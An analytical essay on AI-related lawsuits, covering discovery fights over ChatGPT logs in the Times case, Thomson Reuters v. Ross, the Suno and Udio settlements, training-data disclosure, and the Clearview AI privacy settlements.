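Discovery is expensive and burdensome even for a defendant that never pays damages. OpenAI had to set up machines for the Times's experts to search its training data, and in 2024 the two sides disputed whether OpenAI had destroyed some of the search results. OpenAI said that a change requested by the Times had wiped the folder structure on a temporary drive, and that no data was lost. Even if OpenAI wins, it will normally not recover these costs.

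The biggest fight was over users' conversations, which OpenAI had helped to make relevant. *OpenAI accuses New York Times of 'not telling the full story'* (Metz, 2024) reported that the company called verbatim copying of articles a "rare bug" and suggested that the Times had manipulated its prompts to get examples. The chat logs are the best evidence of how often ordinary users receive copied articles. That frequency bears on the fourth fair use factor, the effect on the market.

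The Times first tried to preserve that evidence by asking the court to make OpenAI keep all user conversations indefinitely, including ones that users had chosen to delete. A 2025 preservation order required the company to keep chats that it would otherwise have erased. The order didn't let the Times read them, but someone who deleted a conversation about an illness or a divorce could no longer count on it being gone, and anything still on a server can leak or be subpoenaed again. OpenAI fought the requirement and says that it later "restored our users' control over their private chats", so the order changed its retention practice only temporarily.

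In May 2025 the Times asked for 1.4 billion ChatGPT conversations, according to OpenAI. By November the dispute had narrowed to 20 million, and a magistrate judge, who handles discovery disputes for the district judge, ordered OpenAI to produce those. OpenAI asked her to reconsider on November 12 and appealed to the district judge on November 24. It had to start complying while the appeal was pending, and the appeal failed.

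OpenAI removed names and other identifying details from the conversations before producing them. It also set up access controls meant to stop the Times from copying or printing anything that isn't directly relevant. These measures make it much less likely that a reader will know whose chat it is, but software can miss identifying details in how people describe their jobs, families and towns. The order to produce chats affected far fewer people than the order to preserve them, but it let outsiders read some. As a litigant, OpenAI had a strong incentive to present the Times as an enemy of privacy, and the Times had a legitimate need for evidence that only OpenAI held.

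The smaller sample was a sensible compromise. If one chat in 100,000 reproduced a news article, a representative sample of 20 million would contain about 200 examples. The full 1.4 billion would contain about 14,000, but the court would learn little more from them about how common copying is. Chat logs can also help a defendant. In September 2026, Microsoft used 8.2 million Copilot logs to argue that the chatbot reproduced articles only to a limited extent, according to a headline from the trade publication that 久遠 writes for.

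According to OpenAI, the magistrate judge and the Times both relied on Anthropic's willingness to produce five million conversations in another suit. OpenAI objected that a competitor's decision did not bind it. Still, Anthropic's concession made a similar request to OpenAI look more reasonable, and neither company's users had a say in it.

The court orders caused these changes in how OpenAI handled data. None of the changes made ChatGPT safer, and the preservation order reduced users' privacy while it was in effect.

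### Whether delay favors the developers

Wilf-Townsend, a law professor at Georgetown, uses the case to argue that courts are too slow to govern AI. He notes that the big legal questions were already fairly obvious when ChatGPT came out in late 2022, including whether training on copyrighted work is legal. More than three years and 105 copyright suits later, the courts had not settled that question. Some cases stalled over which court should hear them, and in others the judge put off the hard question until after discovery. In the first months of 2026, the Times docket went from entry 1,082, a letter about Copilot logs, to entry 1,266, a letter about an expert's deposition.

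AI companies kept expanding while the case went on. Wilf-Townsend points out that the amount Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to invest in AI in 2026 would rank 25th among national economies, between Sweden and Argentina. Anthropic's annualized revenue went from $4 billion to $9 billion in the second half of 2025 and reached nearly $20 billion three months later.

Wilf-Townsend argues that most of the important questions are close enough for a judge to write a plausible opinion either way, and that a judge will find it very hard to choose an answer that they know could wreck an enormous industry. If so, the delay has made a ruling for the developers more likely than it would have been at the start. He tends to hope that training turns out to be fair use, but he objects to how the courts are getting there.

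The first two steps are hard to dispute. The case has moved, though, since he wrote in May 2026 that it seemed nowhere near resolution in the trial court. After the defendants' September motions, the court could rule on fair use fairly soon, and an appeal would likely follow.

The claim about judges is much harder to test. OpenAI clearly hopes that they will consider what is at stake. In January 2024 it mentioned "millions of developers" building on its products, and by late 2026 it wrote on its page about the lawsuit that more than a billion people used its models each week. Law360's *DOJ Backs OpenAI, Microsoft Fair Use Defense In NYT IP Case* reports that the federal government has also told the judge that training on copyrighted texts should not expose developers to broad liability. But we can't tell from either fact whether the judge will be swayed, or whether the government would have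 taken the same position in 2023.

Wilf-Townsend argues that *Bartz* fits his account because Judge Alsup held Anthropic liable only for piracy and so avoided ruling against training itself. I think the case supports his account less than he suggests. Alsup ruled on fair use ten months after the complaint, in less time than the New York court took to decide the partial motions to dismiss, and he still sided with the developer on training. He may simply have thought that training was legal. He was also willing to let Anthropic face damages that could have destroyed it. So if judges are reluctant to upset what companies have built, they probably want to protect the industry rather than any one company.

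A judge could also choose a less disruptive ruling. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, told the court in October 2026 that training was likely fair use but that fetching web pages and reproducing them in a chatbot's answers likely was not. Such a ruling would cost OpenAI money without making its models illegal. A court could also award damages but refuse to order the destruction of any model. Delay might then affect what the plaintiffs receive more than who wins.

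Wilf-Townsend acknowledges that delay does not always help AI companies. Companies that might use AI in health care do not know what they would owe if it harmed a patient, and may sensibly avoid it until the law is clearer. Suppose a tool would save a hospital $200,000 a year, and the hospital sees a 10 percent chance that courts will hold it liable for errors costing $3 million a year. The expected cost is $300,000 a year, more than the tool would save, so the hospital waits, although a quick ruling would have a 90 percent chance of letting it go ahead.

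The two examples are consistent if delay favors whatever people are already doing. OpenAI was already training on news articles when the Times sued, and can continue until somebody stops it. The hospital has not started, so the same uncertainty keeps it from starting. Wilf-Townsend concludes that nobody can tell in advance who will benefit from slow courts. That seems a little too pessimistic, since it is often clear which side has to wait for permission. He recommends that legislators consider clear rules on liability, enforcement by agencies and independent audits, and that judges make more use of their tools for speeding up cases. *Bartz* suggests that the recommendation for judges is realistic.

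### What OpenAI changed while the case ran

OpenAI began signing deals with publishers before the Times sued. By the end of 2023 it had partnerships with the Associated Press and Axel Springer, a German publisher. In 2024 the list grew to more than 20 publications, including The Atlantic, Condé Nast, News Corp and Vox Media. OpenAI had also been negotiating with the Times, and OpenAI (2024) wrote that the talks seemed to be going well as late as December 19, 2023, eight days before the complaint.

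Those talks were mainly about showing Times reporting in ChatGPT in real time, with attribution. OpenAI says it told the Times that the paper's articles did not contribute meaningfully to training. OpenAI had an obvious interest in saying so, but it also had a commercial reason to make such a deal. A model trained last year has no data on today's news, and a chatbot that can quote and link to that news is a better product. OpenAI also wanted non-public archives, which it could get only with the owner's cooperation.

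Fear of lawsuits probably gave OpenAI another reason to sign licensing deals, and gave publishers a better bargaining position. The number of deals grew rapidly after December 2023, which could be because the suit frightened OpenAI or because ChatGPT was becoming a popular way to read the news. According to MarketBeat's *New York Times Q2 2025 Earnings Call Transcript*, the Times made a multiyear AI licensing deal in 2025 with Amazon, which was not a defendant. The deal shows that the Times will accept payment for the use of its work in AI products, and it may help the Times argue that unlicensed copying harms a real market.

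If OpenAI wins on fair use, publishers will find it harder to charge for training on public articles. They could still charge for archives and perhaps for live display, particularly if courts accept Wikimedia's distinction. A publisher that cannot afford to sue has less bargaining power in any of these negotiations, because OpenAI risks little by refusing its terms.

The lawsuit did not create OpenAI's protections against verbatim copying either, though OpenAI may have foreseen that somebody would sue. In July 2023, five months before the suit, OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT feature after learning that it could reproduce live content in unintended ways. It also let publishers block its web crawlers, and the Times did so that August. By January 2024, the company had measures against memorized text and said its recent models were much better at resisting attempts to extract it.

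The complaint may have helped OpenAI improve its blocks on copied text. OpenAI says the Times mentioned during the negotiations that it had found copied text but repeatedly refused to share examples. The complaint gave OpenAI's engineers examples to work from. After June 2025 they also had Alsup's ruling, which gave Anthropic credit for its filters. Blocking copied articles reduces harm to publishers by protecting them from losing readers, and lowers OpenAI's legal exposure. In the suits over chatbot-linked deaths, plaintiffs contrast similar copyright blocks with the safeguards against self-harm.

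## Thomson Reuters v. Ross: a startup that closed while being sued

The Times can afford to pay its lawyers for decades. Ross Intelligence, a startup that sold a search tool to lawyers, closed less than a year after Thomson Reuters, the owner of the legal database Westlaw, sued it in 2020. Ross kept fighting the case after closing, and in September 2026 it lost the first US appeal on whether training an AI system on copyrighted work is fair use.

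### How Ross used Westlaw

Three computer science students at the University of Toronto founded Ross after entering an IBM competition. Their tool took a legal question in plain language and returned relevant passages from about ten million judicial opinions, which nobody owns. According to the appeals court's opinion, *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc* (Montgomery-Reeves, 2026), Ross trained the tool on about 25,000 memos that it hired a company called LegalEase Solutions to write. Each memo paired a legal question with four to six passages from opinions, labeled great, good, topical or irrelevant.

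The memo writers took many of their questions from Westlaw's headnotes. A headnote is a short summary of one point of law in an opinion, written by a Westlaw editor and linked to the passage it summarizes. Headnotes were easy to turn into questions, and the linked passage was usually the "great" answer. Ross's customers never saw the headnotes. Ross Intelligence (2025) told the appeals court that it had used 0.076 percent of Westlaw's 28 million headnotes, or about 21,000.

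Ross openly competed for Westlaw's customers with advertisements comparing the two products, and some law firms switched. According to Stevens & Lee's *Third Circuit Poised to Decide Whether Training an AI Model on Copyrighted Content Is Fair Use*, Thomson Reuters argued that Ross turned to LegalEase only after Thomson Reuters had refused it a license. Brinsa (2026), in *Fair Use Looks Past the Model*, reports that Ross tried to access Westlaw using the login of a law firm that had invested in Ross, and that an employee posed as a solo practitioner when asking about an account.

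### Why Ross closed

The founders announced the shutdown on December 11, 2020. Ross Intelligence's *Announcement* (2020) called the suit "spurious" and said that litigation is expensive no matter how weak the claims are. The founders said the suit had kept them from raising another round of funding and that they were running out of money. LawNext's *Legal research company ROSS to shut down under pressure of Thomson Reuters lawsuit* (2020) reported that the staff would lose their jobs and that customers could move to other platforms, namely Fastcase, vLex and Casetext.

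The founders also said that Ross had insurance for its litigation costs, so the suit probably hurt the company more by deterring investors than by running up legal fees. Suppose an investor who puts $10 million into a startup would normally expect to get $15 million back. If a lawsuit has a 40 percent chance of destroying the company, the expected return falls to $9 million, which is less than the investment, so the investor stays away even though the startup will probably win. Insurance that covers legal fees does not fix this, because the investor can still lose everything.

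Thomson Reuters had billions of dollars in annual revenue. Ross had raised $10.95 million in total, according to PitchBook figures in The Logic's *Ross Intelligence ceases operations citing ongoing Thomson Reuters lawsuit*. The New York Times spent about twice that on AI litigation in six quarters.

The suit probably hastened Ross's closure, though the company might have failed later anyway. Few investors would fund a company whose main product a much larger rival was trying to prove illegal. But Ross had raised most of its money in a single round in October 2017, so it would have needed more by 2020 even without the suit, and some startups in that position fail without being sued. The founders also had an obvious reason to blame the suit rather than their own business.

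The insurance paid for at least part of the defense. ABA Journal's *ROSS Intelligence will shut down amid lawsuit from Thomson Reuters* also reported that Ross would rely on it to keep fighting the lawsuit. It is unclear whether it also covered the appeal five years later.

Ross's lawyers were paid for and it had little left to lose, so it had almost no reason to offer money for a settlement. Thomson Reuters could not expect much money from a company with no income, beyond whatever the insurance might cover. But Thomson Reuters is a repeat player with a large database to protect, and a ruling against one copier would discourage others. Ross wanted a precedent too. Its co-founder Andrew Arruda told LawNext that it was fighting for "every legal tech startup that exists today".

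### The 2025 ruling and the appeal

The trial judge, Stephanos Bibas, was an appeals judge who had taken on a district court case. In 2023 he left most of the dispute, including fair use, to a jury. In his 2025 opinion for the U.S. District Court for the District of Delaware, he wrote that he had studied the material again shortly before the trial he had set for August 2024 and decided that he had not gone far enough. He postponed the trial and asked for new arguments.

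In February 2025 Bibas ruled that Ross had infringed 2,243 headnotes and that its copying was not fair use. The number came partly from Ross's own expert, who had identified 2,830 headnotes that closely matched the memo questions but differed from the underlying opinions. Bibas compared them one by one and kept those where no reasonable juror could doubt the copying.

Bibas decided the second and third fair use factors, the nature of the work and the amount copied, in Ross's favor, but sided with Thomson Reuters on the purpose of the use and market harm. Sookman (2025), in *AI training copyright infringement and fair use Thomson Reuters v Ross*, quotes his finding that Ross threatened two markets, one for legal research and one for "data to train legal AIs". Ballard Spahr (2025) notes that Bibas considered harm to a potential market sufficient, whether or not Thomson Reuters had ever used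 its headnotes in that second market. Four months later, Judge Alsup took nearly the opposite view in *Bartz*, holding that authors have no right to income from a market for training licenses.

Both sides asked for an appeal before any trial on the remaining issues. The Third Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Delaware, Pennsylvania and New Jersey, affirmed Bibas's ruling on September 29, 2026. Judge Tamika Montgomery-Reeves called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case".

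She first held that the headnotes were original enough for copyright, because editors had to choose which points to summarize and how to word them. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) argues that the court misapplied the merger doctrine, under which copyright does not protect wording when there are only a few ways to express an idea. The objection has some merit, since Thomson Reuters tells its editors to be accurate and generally to follow the court's language. If one company can own the obvious way to state a rule of law, competitors find it harder to describe the law.

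Montgomery-Reeves judged fair use by the purpose of Ross's product rather than by its training. Ross argued that Westlaw shows headnotes to readers, while Ross only used them to teach a machine. She accepted that this was arguably a slight difference, but both companies were using the headnotes to help people find relevant law, so Ross's use was "minimally transformative, at best". Google's scanning of whole libraries had been fair because its search tool served a different purpose from the books and could send readers to buy them. Earlier software cases had allowed copying that was necessary to make programs work together. Ross, however, could have written its own questions from ten million free opinions, and Brinsa reports the court's answer that "ease is not a justification for copying".

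She also disagreed with Bibas about the amount copied, reasoning that each headnote was a complete work and that Ross had taken more than it needed. The last factor favored Thomson Reuters because Ross was building a substitute for Westlaw.

Ross asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the panel had "asked the wrong question" at every turn, according to Law360's *Westlaw AI Fight Warrants Full Court Review, 3rd Circ. Told*. The court refused on December 2, 2026, and Ross now plans to take the case to the Supreme Court (Faisal, 2026, *AI Copyright Case Heads to the Supreme Court After Appeals Court Refuses Rehearing*).

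### A precedent from a company with no product

The ruling could not change Ross's behavior, because Ross had shut down in January 2021. Its customers would have gone elsewhere even if it had won. The decision can affect only the behavior of other developers, who had no control over how Ross collected its data or argued its case.

The ruling's effect on other AI developers depends on how far courts extend it. Montgomery-Reeves pointed out that Ross's system was "not a generative AI", since it returned existing passages and did not write new ones. Thomson Reuters had asked for a narrow ruling. Its brief conceded that copying to train an AI might be fair in other circumstances, according to Practice Source's *Thomson Reuters blasts appeal in dispute over Westlaw copying*. Jahner (2026), in *First AI Copyright Appeal's Reach Hinges on Market Impact Issue*, lists two further differences from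 the suits against Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI: headnotes are less creative than most of the works in those suits, and Ross competed more directly with the company it copied.

These differences do not all help the big developers. Novels and songs get stronger protection than headnotes, so developers that copy them start in a weaker position on the second fair use factor. *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* (Madigan, 2026), a Copyright Alliance post, takes the copyright owners' side of this argument. The court's approach most threatens products that do the same job as the work they learned from. A chatbot that answers questions about today's news is closer to Ross than one that helps someone write a cover letter.

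Courts in New York and California, where most of the large cases are, do not have to follow the Third Circuit, but trial courts in Delaware do. Many American startups are incorporated there, so a copyright owner can often sue them there and start with a favorable precedent.

Wilf-Townsend argues that judges will hesitate to wreck a large industry. The ruling against Ross fits his argument, because the first appeals court to reject fair use for AI training did so against a company with no product, staff or users left to protect. But it is weak evidence, since Ross's direct competition with Westlaw would have hurt its case even if the company had been thriving.

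### Suno and Udio: settlements that changed the product

Suno and Udio sell tools that generate songs from a written prompt. The three major record labels, Universal, Sony and Warner, sued both startups in June 2024 for training on the labels' recordings. Some of these disputes have ended in settlements paired with licenses (Ryan, Baptista and Lee, *AI Litigation Roundup*, 2026).

Universal settled with Udio in October 2025, and Warner settled with Udio and Suno the following month. Udio agreed to turn its service into a "walled garden", where people can make and play songs but not take them elsewhere, and it switched off downloads almost at once. Suno said it would replace its existing models with licensed ones in 2026 and let only paying users download songs, up to a cap. At the end of 2025, Universal and Sony were still suing Suno, and Sony was still suing Udio.

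The suits clearly caused these changes, since the companies announced them as part of the deals. The changes went further than the $1.5 billion settlement in *Bartz*, which did not affect Anthropic's products. The restrictions keep generated songs off other services, which reduces one kind of harm by protecting musicians from some competition. They also protect the labels' market position, and Udio's customers lost a feature they had been paying for.

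Unlike Ross, Suno had no trouble raising money while being sued. It announced a $250 million funding round in November 2025, days before the Warner deal, when all three labels still had claims against it. Investors may accept the risk of a lawsuit when a company is growing fast and can expect to settle by buying a license, which requires a copyright owner willing to sell one. The labels were willing to license, but Thomson Reuters would not license to a direct competitor.

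### Who can afford to pay

Supporters can say these suits make developers pay for what they use, as other businesses pay for their materials. Ross is a fairly good example, because it could have written its questions from free court opinions but took the headnotes to save work. The founders' hope of making legal research cheaper doesn't change that, especially as Ross advertised prices "in line with" Westlaw's.

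But a developer can pay for training material only if someone will sell it and the developer has the money. Alsup allowed training on purchased books, but Anthropic would have needed $140 million to replace its pirated copies with new ones, nearly thirteen times what Ross raised in total. Anthropic could afford a settlement far larger than that, while Clearview AI, a facial recognition company short of cash, settled by promising a share of its value.

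Ryan and colleagues write that litigation is driving licensing deals, and each deal takes lawyers and time. A large developer can spread that cost over millions of users. Collective licensing, in which one body sells rights for many owners, would help small developers by replacing thousands of negotiations with one, but that body would have a good deal of power over the price. The White House suggested in March 2026 that Congress consider collective licensing.

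There is little evidence that copyright suits have concentrated the AI market. Other legal research companies supported Ross in the *Brief of Amici Curiae Next-Generation Legal Research and Technology Platforms* (2025), so the concern extends beyond Ross. Thomson Reuters bought Casetext, one of the platforms that took in Ross's customers, for $650 million in 2023. The purchase removed another independent rival, but it also shows a small company could build a valuable legal AI product in Westlaw's market. Computing costs probably keep far more startups from training large models than copyright does.

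### Open datasets and disclosure

Copyright pressure has had a clearer effect on public datasets. Books3 is the pirated collection of books that Anthropic downloaded in 2021. An independent developer released it partly so that small groups could train on the kind of data that large companies had. Its host removed it in 2023 after a Danish anti-piracy group demanded it. Companies like Anthropic already had copies, so the removal mainly affected newcomers.

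One legal substitute is the Common Pile, a large collection of public-domain and openly licensed text that the nonprofit EleutherAI and its partners released in June 2025. Models trained on it performed about as well as Meta's models of similar size from 2023. That is useful for research, but open developers were still roughly two years behind.

Developers also have a reason to disclose less about their training data, because plaintiffs can use those disclosures against them. In February 2023, Meta listed Books3 as a source in its paper on the first LLaMA model, and the authors who sued Meta that July used the paper as evidence. In its Llama 2 paper later that month, Meta described the data only in general terms. Meta had probably written most of that paper before the complaint, so the suit may not explain the change. OpenAI had already withheld the details of GPT-4's training data in March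 2023, citing competition and safety.

Stella Biderman, EleutherAI's executive director, gave more direct evidence in 2025. She wrote that lawsuits had sharply reduced what companies disclose without meaningfully changing how they get data. Researchers at some companies had told her group that they could not publish certain work on data because of lawsuits. Biderman's group makes open datasets and so has a stake in the question, but companies do have an incentive to disclose less. Anthropic's catalogs helped the plaintiffs in *Bartz* identify the class, so a developer could conclude that keeping good records is legally risky.

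Discovery, by contrast, forces companies to disclose what they did, which is how the public learned about Anthropic's seven million pirated books and Ross's 25,000 memos. But this information comes out years late, and only about companies that were sued. Since January 2026, a California law has required developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training data. Candor is less of a disadvantage when a rule applies to every developer, although a summary vague enough to be of little use to plaintiffs would also be of little use to researchers.

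## Clearview AI: privacy suits against a company that could not pay

Copyright helps people who wrote or recorded something, but someone who only appears in a photograph has to rely on privacy law, which varies greatly among US states. The suits against Clearview AI, a New York facial recognition startup, show how much money can depend on those differences.

Clearview copies photographs from public websites, including social networks, news sites and the payment app Venmo. Its software measures the geometry of each face and stores the result as a "facial vector", which it uses to match pictures of the same person. A customer uploads a photo of a stranger and gets back matching photos from the database, with links to the pages they came from. Those pages may reveal the stranger's name, friends, politics and religion, according to *In re Clearview AI, Inc. Consumer Privacy Litigation* (2026),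 an opinion from the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin. The database held more than 60 billion images by 2025, the National Law Review reported.

Clearview's early customers included private companies that wanted to identify people in surveillance footage. The New York Times exposed the business in January 2020, and people whose faces were in its database soon sued in Illinois and New York. Eleven of the suits ended up before one federal judge in Illinois, Sharon Johnson Coleman.

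### What a face is worth in Illinois

The Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA), passed in 2008, requires companies to get people's permission before collecting their fingerprints or face geometry, and lets individuals sue companies that don't. A plaintiff can collect $1,000 for a negligent violation or $5,000 for a reckless or intentional one, plus lawyers' fees, without proving financial loss. Unlike an author seeking statutory damages for copying, the plaintiff doesn't have to register anything first.

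If Clearview had the faces of one million Illinois residents, it would owe them $1 billion at the lower rate and $5 billion at the higher one. The company was worth about $225 million in January 2024. At $1,000 each, claims from 225,000 people, less than 2 percent of the state's population, would equal its entire value.

Potential damages used to be even higher because the Illinois Supreme Court had counted every scan as a separate violation. Duane Morris' *Seventh Circuit Holds BIPA Amendment Applies Retroactively* describes the case of Reginald Clay, who said the Union Pacific railroad had scanned his fingerprint about 1,500 times to let him into its facilities. At $5,000 a scan, the railroad could have owed him $7.5 million. ArentFox Schiff's *Damages-Limiting Amendment to BIPA Applies Retroactively* explains that Illinois amended the law in August 2024 to base damages on the number of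 people and collection methods rather than the number of scans. The most Clay could recover for the repeated scans fell to $5,000.

On April 1, 2026, the Seventh Circuit applied the amendment to pending cases, reasoning that the legislature had changed only the remedy and not what counts as a violation (Illinois State Bar Association summary, *Clay v. Union Pacific Railroad Company*). Experts expect settlements to shrink as a result (Law360, *Biggest Illinois Decisions Of 2026*, 2026).

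A company with millions of users in Illinois could still owe very large damages. Young (2026), in *Apple faces $32.5bn Illinois lawsuit over iPhone face scans*, reports that Apple could owe up to $32.5 billion, or $5,000 for each of 6.5 million people, in a class action over face scans in the iPhone's photo software. Holland (2026), in *Apple can’t escape trial in massive class action over photo face scans*, reports that a judge largely rejected Apple's attempt to avoid a trial in October. The statute sets the same damages for software that sorts people's own photos by face as for a tool that identifies strangers, though the first seems a much milder intrusion.

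### The ACLU settlement restricted sales

The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) sued Clearview under BIPA in 2020. The ACLU represented groups that work with sex workers, undocumented immigrants and survivors of domestic violence, who could be in danger if a stranger recognized them. Clearview argued that the First Amendment protected its work, and that BIPA did not cover photographs or reach conduct outside Illinois.

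The ACLU and Clearview settled in May 2022, and Clearview admitted no wrongdoing. In the ACLU's *Signed Settlement Agreement*, Clearview accepted a permanent nationwide injunction against giving private companies and individuals access to its database, paid or free, with limited exceptions. It also agreed to stop selling to anyone in Illinois, including the police, for five years and to let the state's residents opt out, according to DAIL's *ACLU v Clearview AI, Inc*, an entry in a university database of AI lawsuits. Police officers elsewhere lost the free trials that some had used without their employers' approval (CyberScoop's *Clearview AI agrees to not sell its facial recognition database*).

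Clearview had made some of these changes before the injunction, and The Verge noted that the deal formalized them. BuzzFeed News reported in May 2020, before the ACLU sued, that Clearview was cancelling its private customers' accounts. Clearview said so in a court filing while trying to avoid an injunction in one of the class suits. So the earlier litigation probably produced the change, and the ACLU's suit made it permanent. Permanence matters because a company that has only promised to leave a profitable market can return once the lawsuits end.

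This change reduced harm, because a stalker or a suspicious employer can no longer buy a search from Clearview, whether or not the victim could afford to sue. But the settlement left the company free to keep collecting faces and selling searches to government agencies outside Illinois. The database held more than 20 billion images when the ACLU settled, and it roughly tripled over the next three years.

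Clearview's lack of money did not prevent this deal, because a company that cannot pay damages can still obey an order to stop doing something. Clearview had already stopped doing most of what the ACLU wanted to end. The ACLU is also a repeat player that cares more about the rules than about a payout. The class action had different lawyers, who would get paid only when their clients did.

### The class settlement offered a share of the company

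The first settlement talks in the class action failed in 2022 because Clearview could not make a large payment. The mediator, retired federal judge Wayne Andersen, said Clearview could not pay even a judgment in the tens of millions of dollars. In 2023 the two sides agreed that the class would take a share of the company instead.

If Clearview went public, merged or sold itself, the class would get the value of a 23 percent stake, which future investments could dilute. A court-appointed settlement master could also sell the stake, or demand 17 percent of the revenue Clearview had earned since final approval, as long as he did so by September 30, 2027. Judge Coleman gave final approval on March 20, 2025, and valued the stake at $51.75 million, but acknowledged that it "could shrink or grow" with the company (Bloomberg Tax's *Clearview AI Gets Settlement Approved in Face-Scan Privacy Case*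 (2025)). The cash option might be worth much less. If Clearview earned $20 million a year, 17 percent would come to about $8.6 million by the deadline.

The deal divided the stake according to where people lived. The last column of the table shows what each person would get, before lawyers' fees, if the stake sold for $51.75 million and 1 percent of each state's residents filed claims.

| Home state | Claims against Clearview | Shares per person | Payment per person |
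|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois | BIPA, with $1,000 or $5,000 per violation | 10 | $71 |
| California | Several, including one with fixed damages of $750 | 5 | $36 |
| Virginia | Misuse of identity and computer crime, with possible punitive damages | 5 | $36 |
| New York | State civil rights law, with no claim for fixed damages | 5 | $36 |
| Anywhere else | Unjust enrichment | 1 | $7 |

Unjust enrichment is a claim that someone should hand over what they unfairly gained at another's expense. A Texan relying on it would get a tenth as much as an Illinois resident, although Clearview had done the same thing to both. The difference came from state law, not from how badly anyone was hurt. New Yorkers, who did not claim fixed damages, would get as much as Californians, so having a specific statute to sue under seems to have mattered too.

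None of the eight original class representatives accepted the deal. According to the class's lead lawyers, the representatives' own attorneys had suggested settling only for limits on Clearview's conduct, litigating until the company went bankrupt, or pursuing its customers. The last option was a way to find a defendant better able to pay, and the department store Macy's was already a defendant. The lead lawyers found four new representatives.

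On July 13, 2026, the Seventh Circuit threw out Coleman's approval of the settlement. Every representative who had backed the deal lived in one of the four favored states, so nobody had negotiated solely for people who would get one share. The judges thought the ranking of the claims was probably right, but they could not tell whether ten to one was a fair ratio. They sent the case back to Coleman, and the parties are free to negotiate a very different deal.

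### What it means for victims to own part of the company

The class settlement would not have required Clearview to change its business practices. Attorneys general from 24 states and the District of Columbia supported the objectors on appeal (Biometric Update's *No end in sight for Clearview's US biometric data privacy lawsuits*). They argued that if the court would not order Clearview to stop using class members' faces, the settlement should at least let everyone in the country opt out (Bloomberg Law's *Clearview AI Biometric Deal Faces Renewed Pushback From States* (2025)).

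The two class members who appealed, Robert Weissman and Rick Claypool, also objected that victims would profit from the growth of the business that had invaded their privacy. Most victims would have little financial reason to support facial recognition, since the Illinois claimant in the table would get only $142 instead of $71 if Clearview doubled in value. The settlement master would have a stronger conflict, because he would have a legal duty to get the class as much money as he could, and a big new surveillance contract might help him do that while harming the people he represented.

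The larger problem is that the stake would give Clearview's other owners no reason to be more careful. Suppose a new surveillance product would add $50 million to the company's value. The other owners would keep 77 percent, or $38.5 million, so they would still launch it. If they had to pay $1,000 for every new face, they might not. Giving up the stake penalizes the company for its past conduct, but the share given up stays at 23 percent however intrusive its future products are.

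The Seventh Circuit rejected these objections, and its reasons are fairly persuasive on compensation. Clearview was unlikely to give up its business voluntarily, and a trial might have used up its assets before it paid anyone. In a bankruptcy, class members would have been ordinary creditors who might recover only a small fraction of what they were owed. Bankruptcy might have done more for privacy, though a buyer could have acquired the database and continued the business. Coleman also pointed out that police had used Clearview to solve crimes and clear wrongly accused people, so not everyone would want it shut down.

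New statutes have changed Clearview's conduct more than the class settlement would have. When states passed privacy laws that covered its business, Clearview either let their residents opt out, as in California and Virginia, or stopped doing business there. New Yorkers could not opt out as of the July ruling, although the state senate had passed a biometric privacy bill in June 2026.

### Privacy suits against makers of language models

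Language model developers also copy enormous amounts of the public web, including personal details that people posted for other reasons. In June 2023, anonymous plaintiffs sued OpenAI and Microsoft over this in California, putting the possible damages at $3 billion. They dropped the suit that September. Judge Vince Chhabria dismissed a similar case in May 2024, saying the extremely long complaint contained so much distracting material that he could hardly assess the legal claims. A judge dismissed a third suit, against Google, the following month. Its plaintiffs then filed a shorter complaint that dropped the privacy claims and kept copyright, which offers statutory damages.

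The two dismissals were due in large part to how the lawyers had written their complaints, so they did not settle whether scraping violates anyone's privacy. But better-written complaints would still have faced other obstacles. A plaintiff in federal court needs a concrete injury, and someone whose old forum post ended up in a training set has usually lost no money and may never see a model repeat it. Some plaintiffs invoked wiretap laws, which provide fixed damages, but those laws are about intercepting communications and are a poor fit for copying public pages. An unjust enrichment claim does not need a statute, but the Seventh Circuit called the one against Clearview "speculative", partly because the company had taken only photos that were already public. OpenAI and Google can make much the same argument about text.

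People who type private information into a chatbot are in a stronger position, because they never published it. In September 2026 two ChatGPT users sued OpenAI, alleging that it let outside contractors review millions of conversations without users' consent (Law360, *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*). On October 13 a mother in Hawaii filed a proposed class action on behalf of her children, aged 12 and 16, and everyone else in the country who had accepted ChatGPT's terms and used it before turning 18. Eight states sued OpenAI the next day, partly over children's data (Bernard and Hendrix 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*).

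The mother's lawyers argue that California law voids the terms for minors, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Sued in Class Action Over Children's ChatGPT Data* (2026). A child can open an account by giving a name, claiming to be at least 13 and clicking "Continue". If the terms are void, OpenAI had no valid permission to train on what children typed. The clause requiring private arbitration would also be void, removing an important obstacle to a class action. The lawyers say nobody has asked a California court to apply these laws to an AI company before, and no judge has ruled on the argument yet.

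The plaintiffs suing OpenAI want a share of the company, or its cash value, in proportion to the data that children supplied. They compare OpenAI to a thief who turns stolen grapes into wine and then owes the owner for the wine. The Clearview class asked for equity because the company had little cash, whereas these plaintiffs want it because they believe OpenAI is worth more than $1 trillion. Someone would have to estimate how much of that value came from children's data. At a valuation of $1 trillion, a 0.1 percent share would be worth $1 billion and a 0.001 percent share would be worth $10 million. Under a law like BIPA, one million children could claim $1 billion at the lower rate of $1,000 each, without estimating the value of their conversations.

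The federal Children's Online Privacy Protection Act generally requires a company to get a parent's consent before it collects personal information from a child under 13. The act protects the 12-year-old in this case, but the family cannot sue under it because it leaves enforcement to the Federal Trade Commission and the states. A medical secret that a child tells a chatbot is surely more sensitive than a fingerprint scanned by a time clock, but the person whose fingerprint was scanned has a far simpler claim in Illinois.

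### Italy's ban and its annulled fine

The Garante, Italy's data protection regulator, opened an inquiry into OpenAI without needing a plaintiff, after press reports of a ChatGPT bug on March 20, 2023 (Garante's *Provvedimento 2 novembre 2024 n. 755* (2024)). Ten days later it temporarily banned OpenAI from processing the data of people in Italy. Within weeks OpenAI had added a privacy notice, a way to opt out of training and an age check, and ChatGPT was available in Italy again. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) attributes these changes to the ban, and the timing strongly supports this. The opt-out and the age check would be worth having even if nobody could sue, although an age check protects children only if they cannot easily lie about their age.

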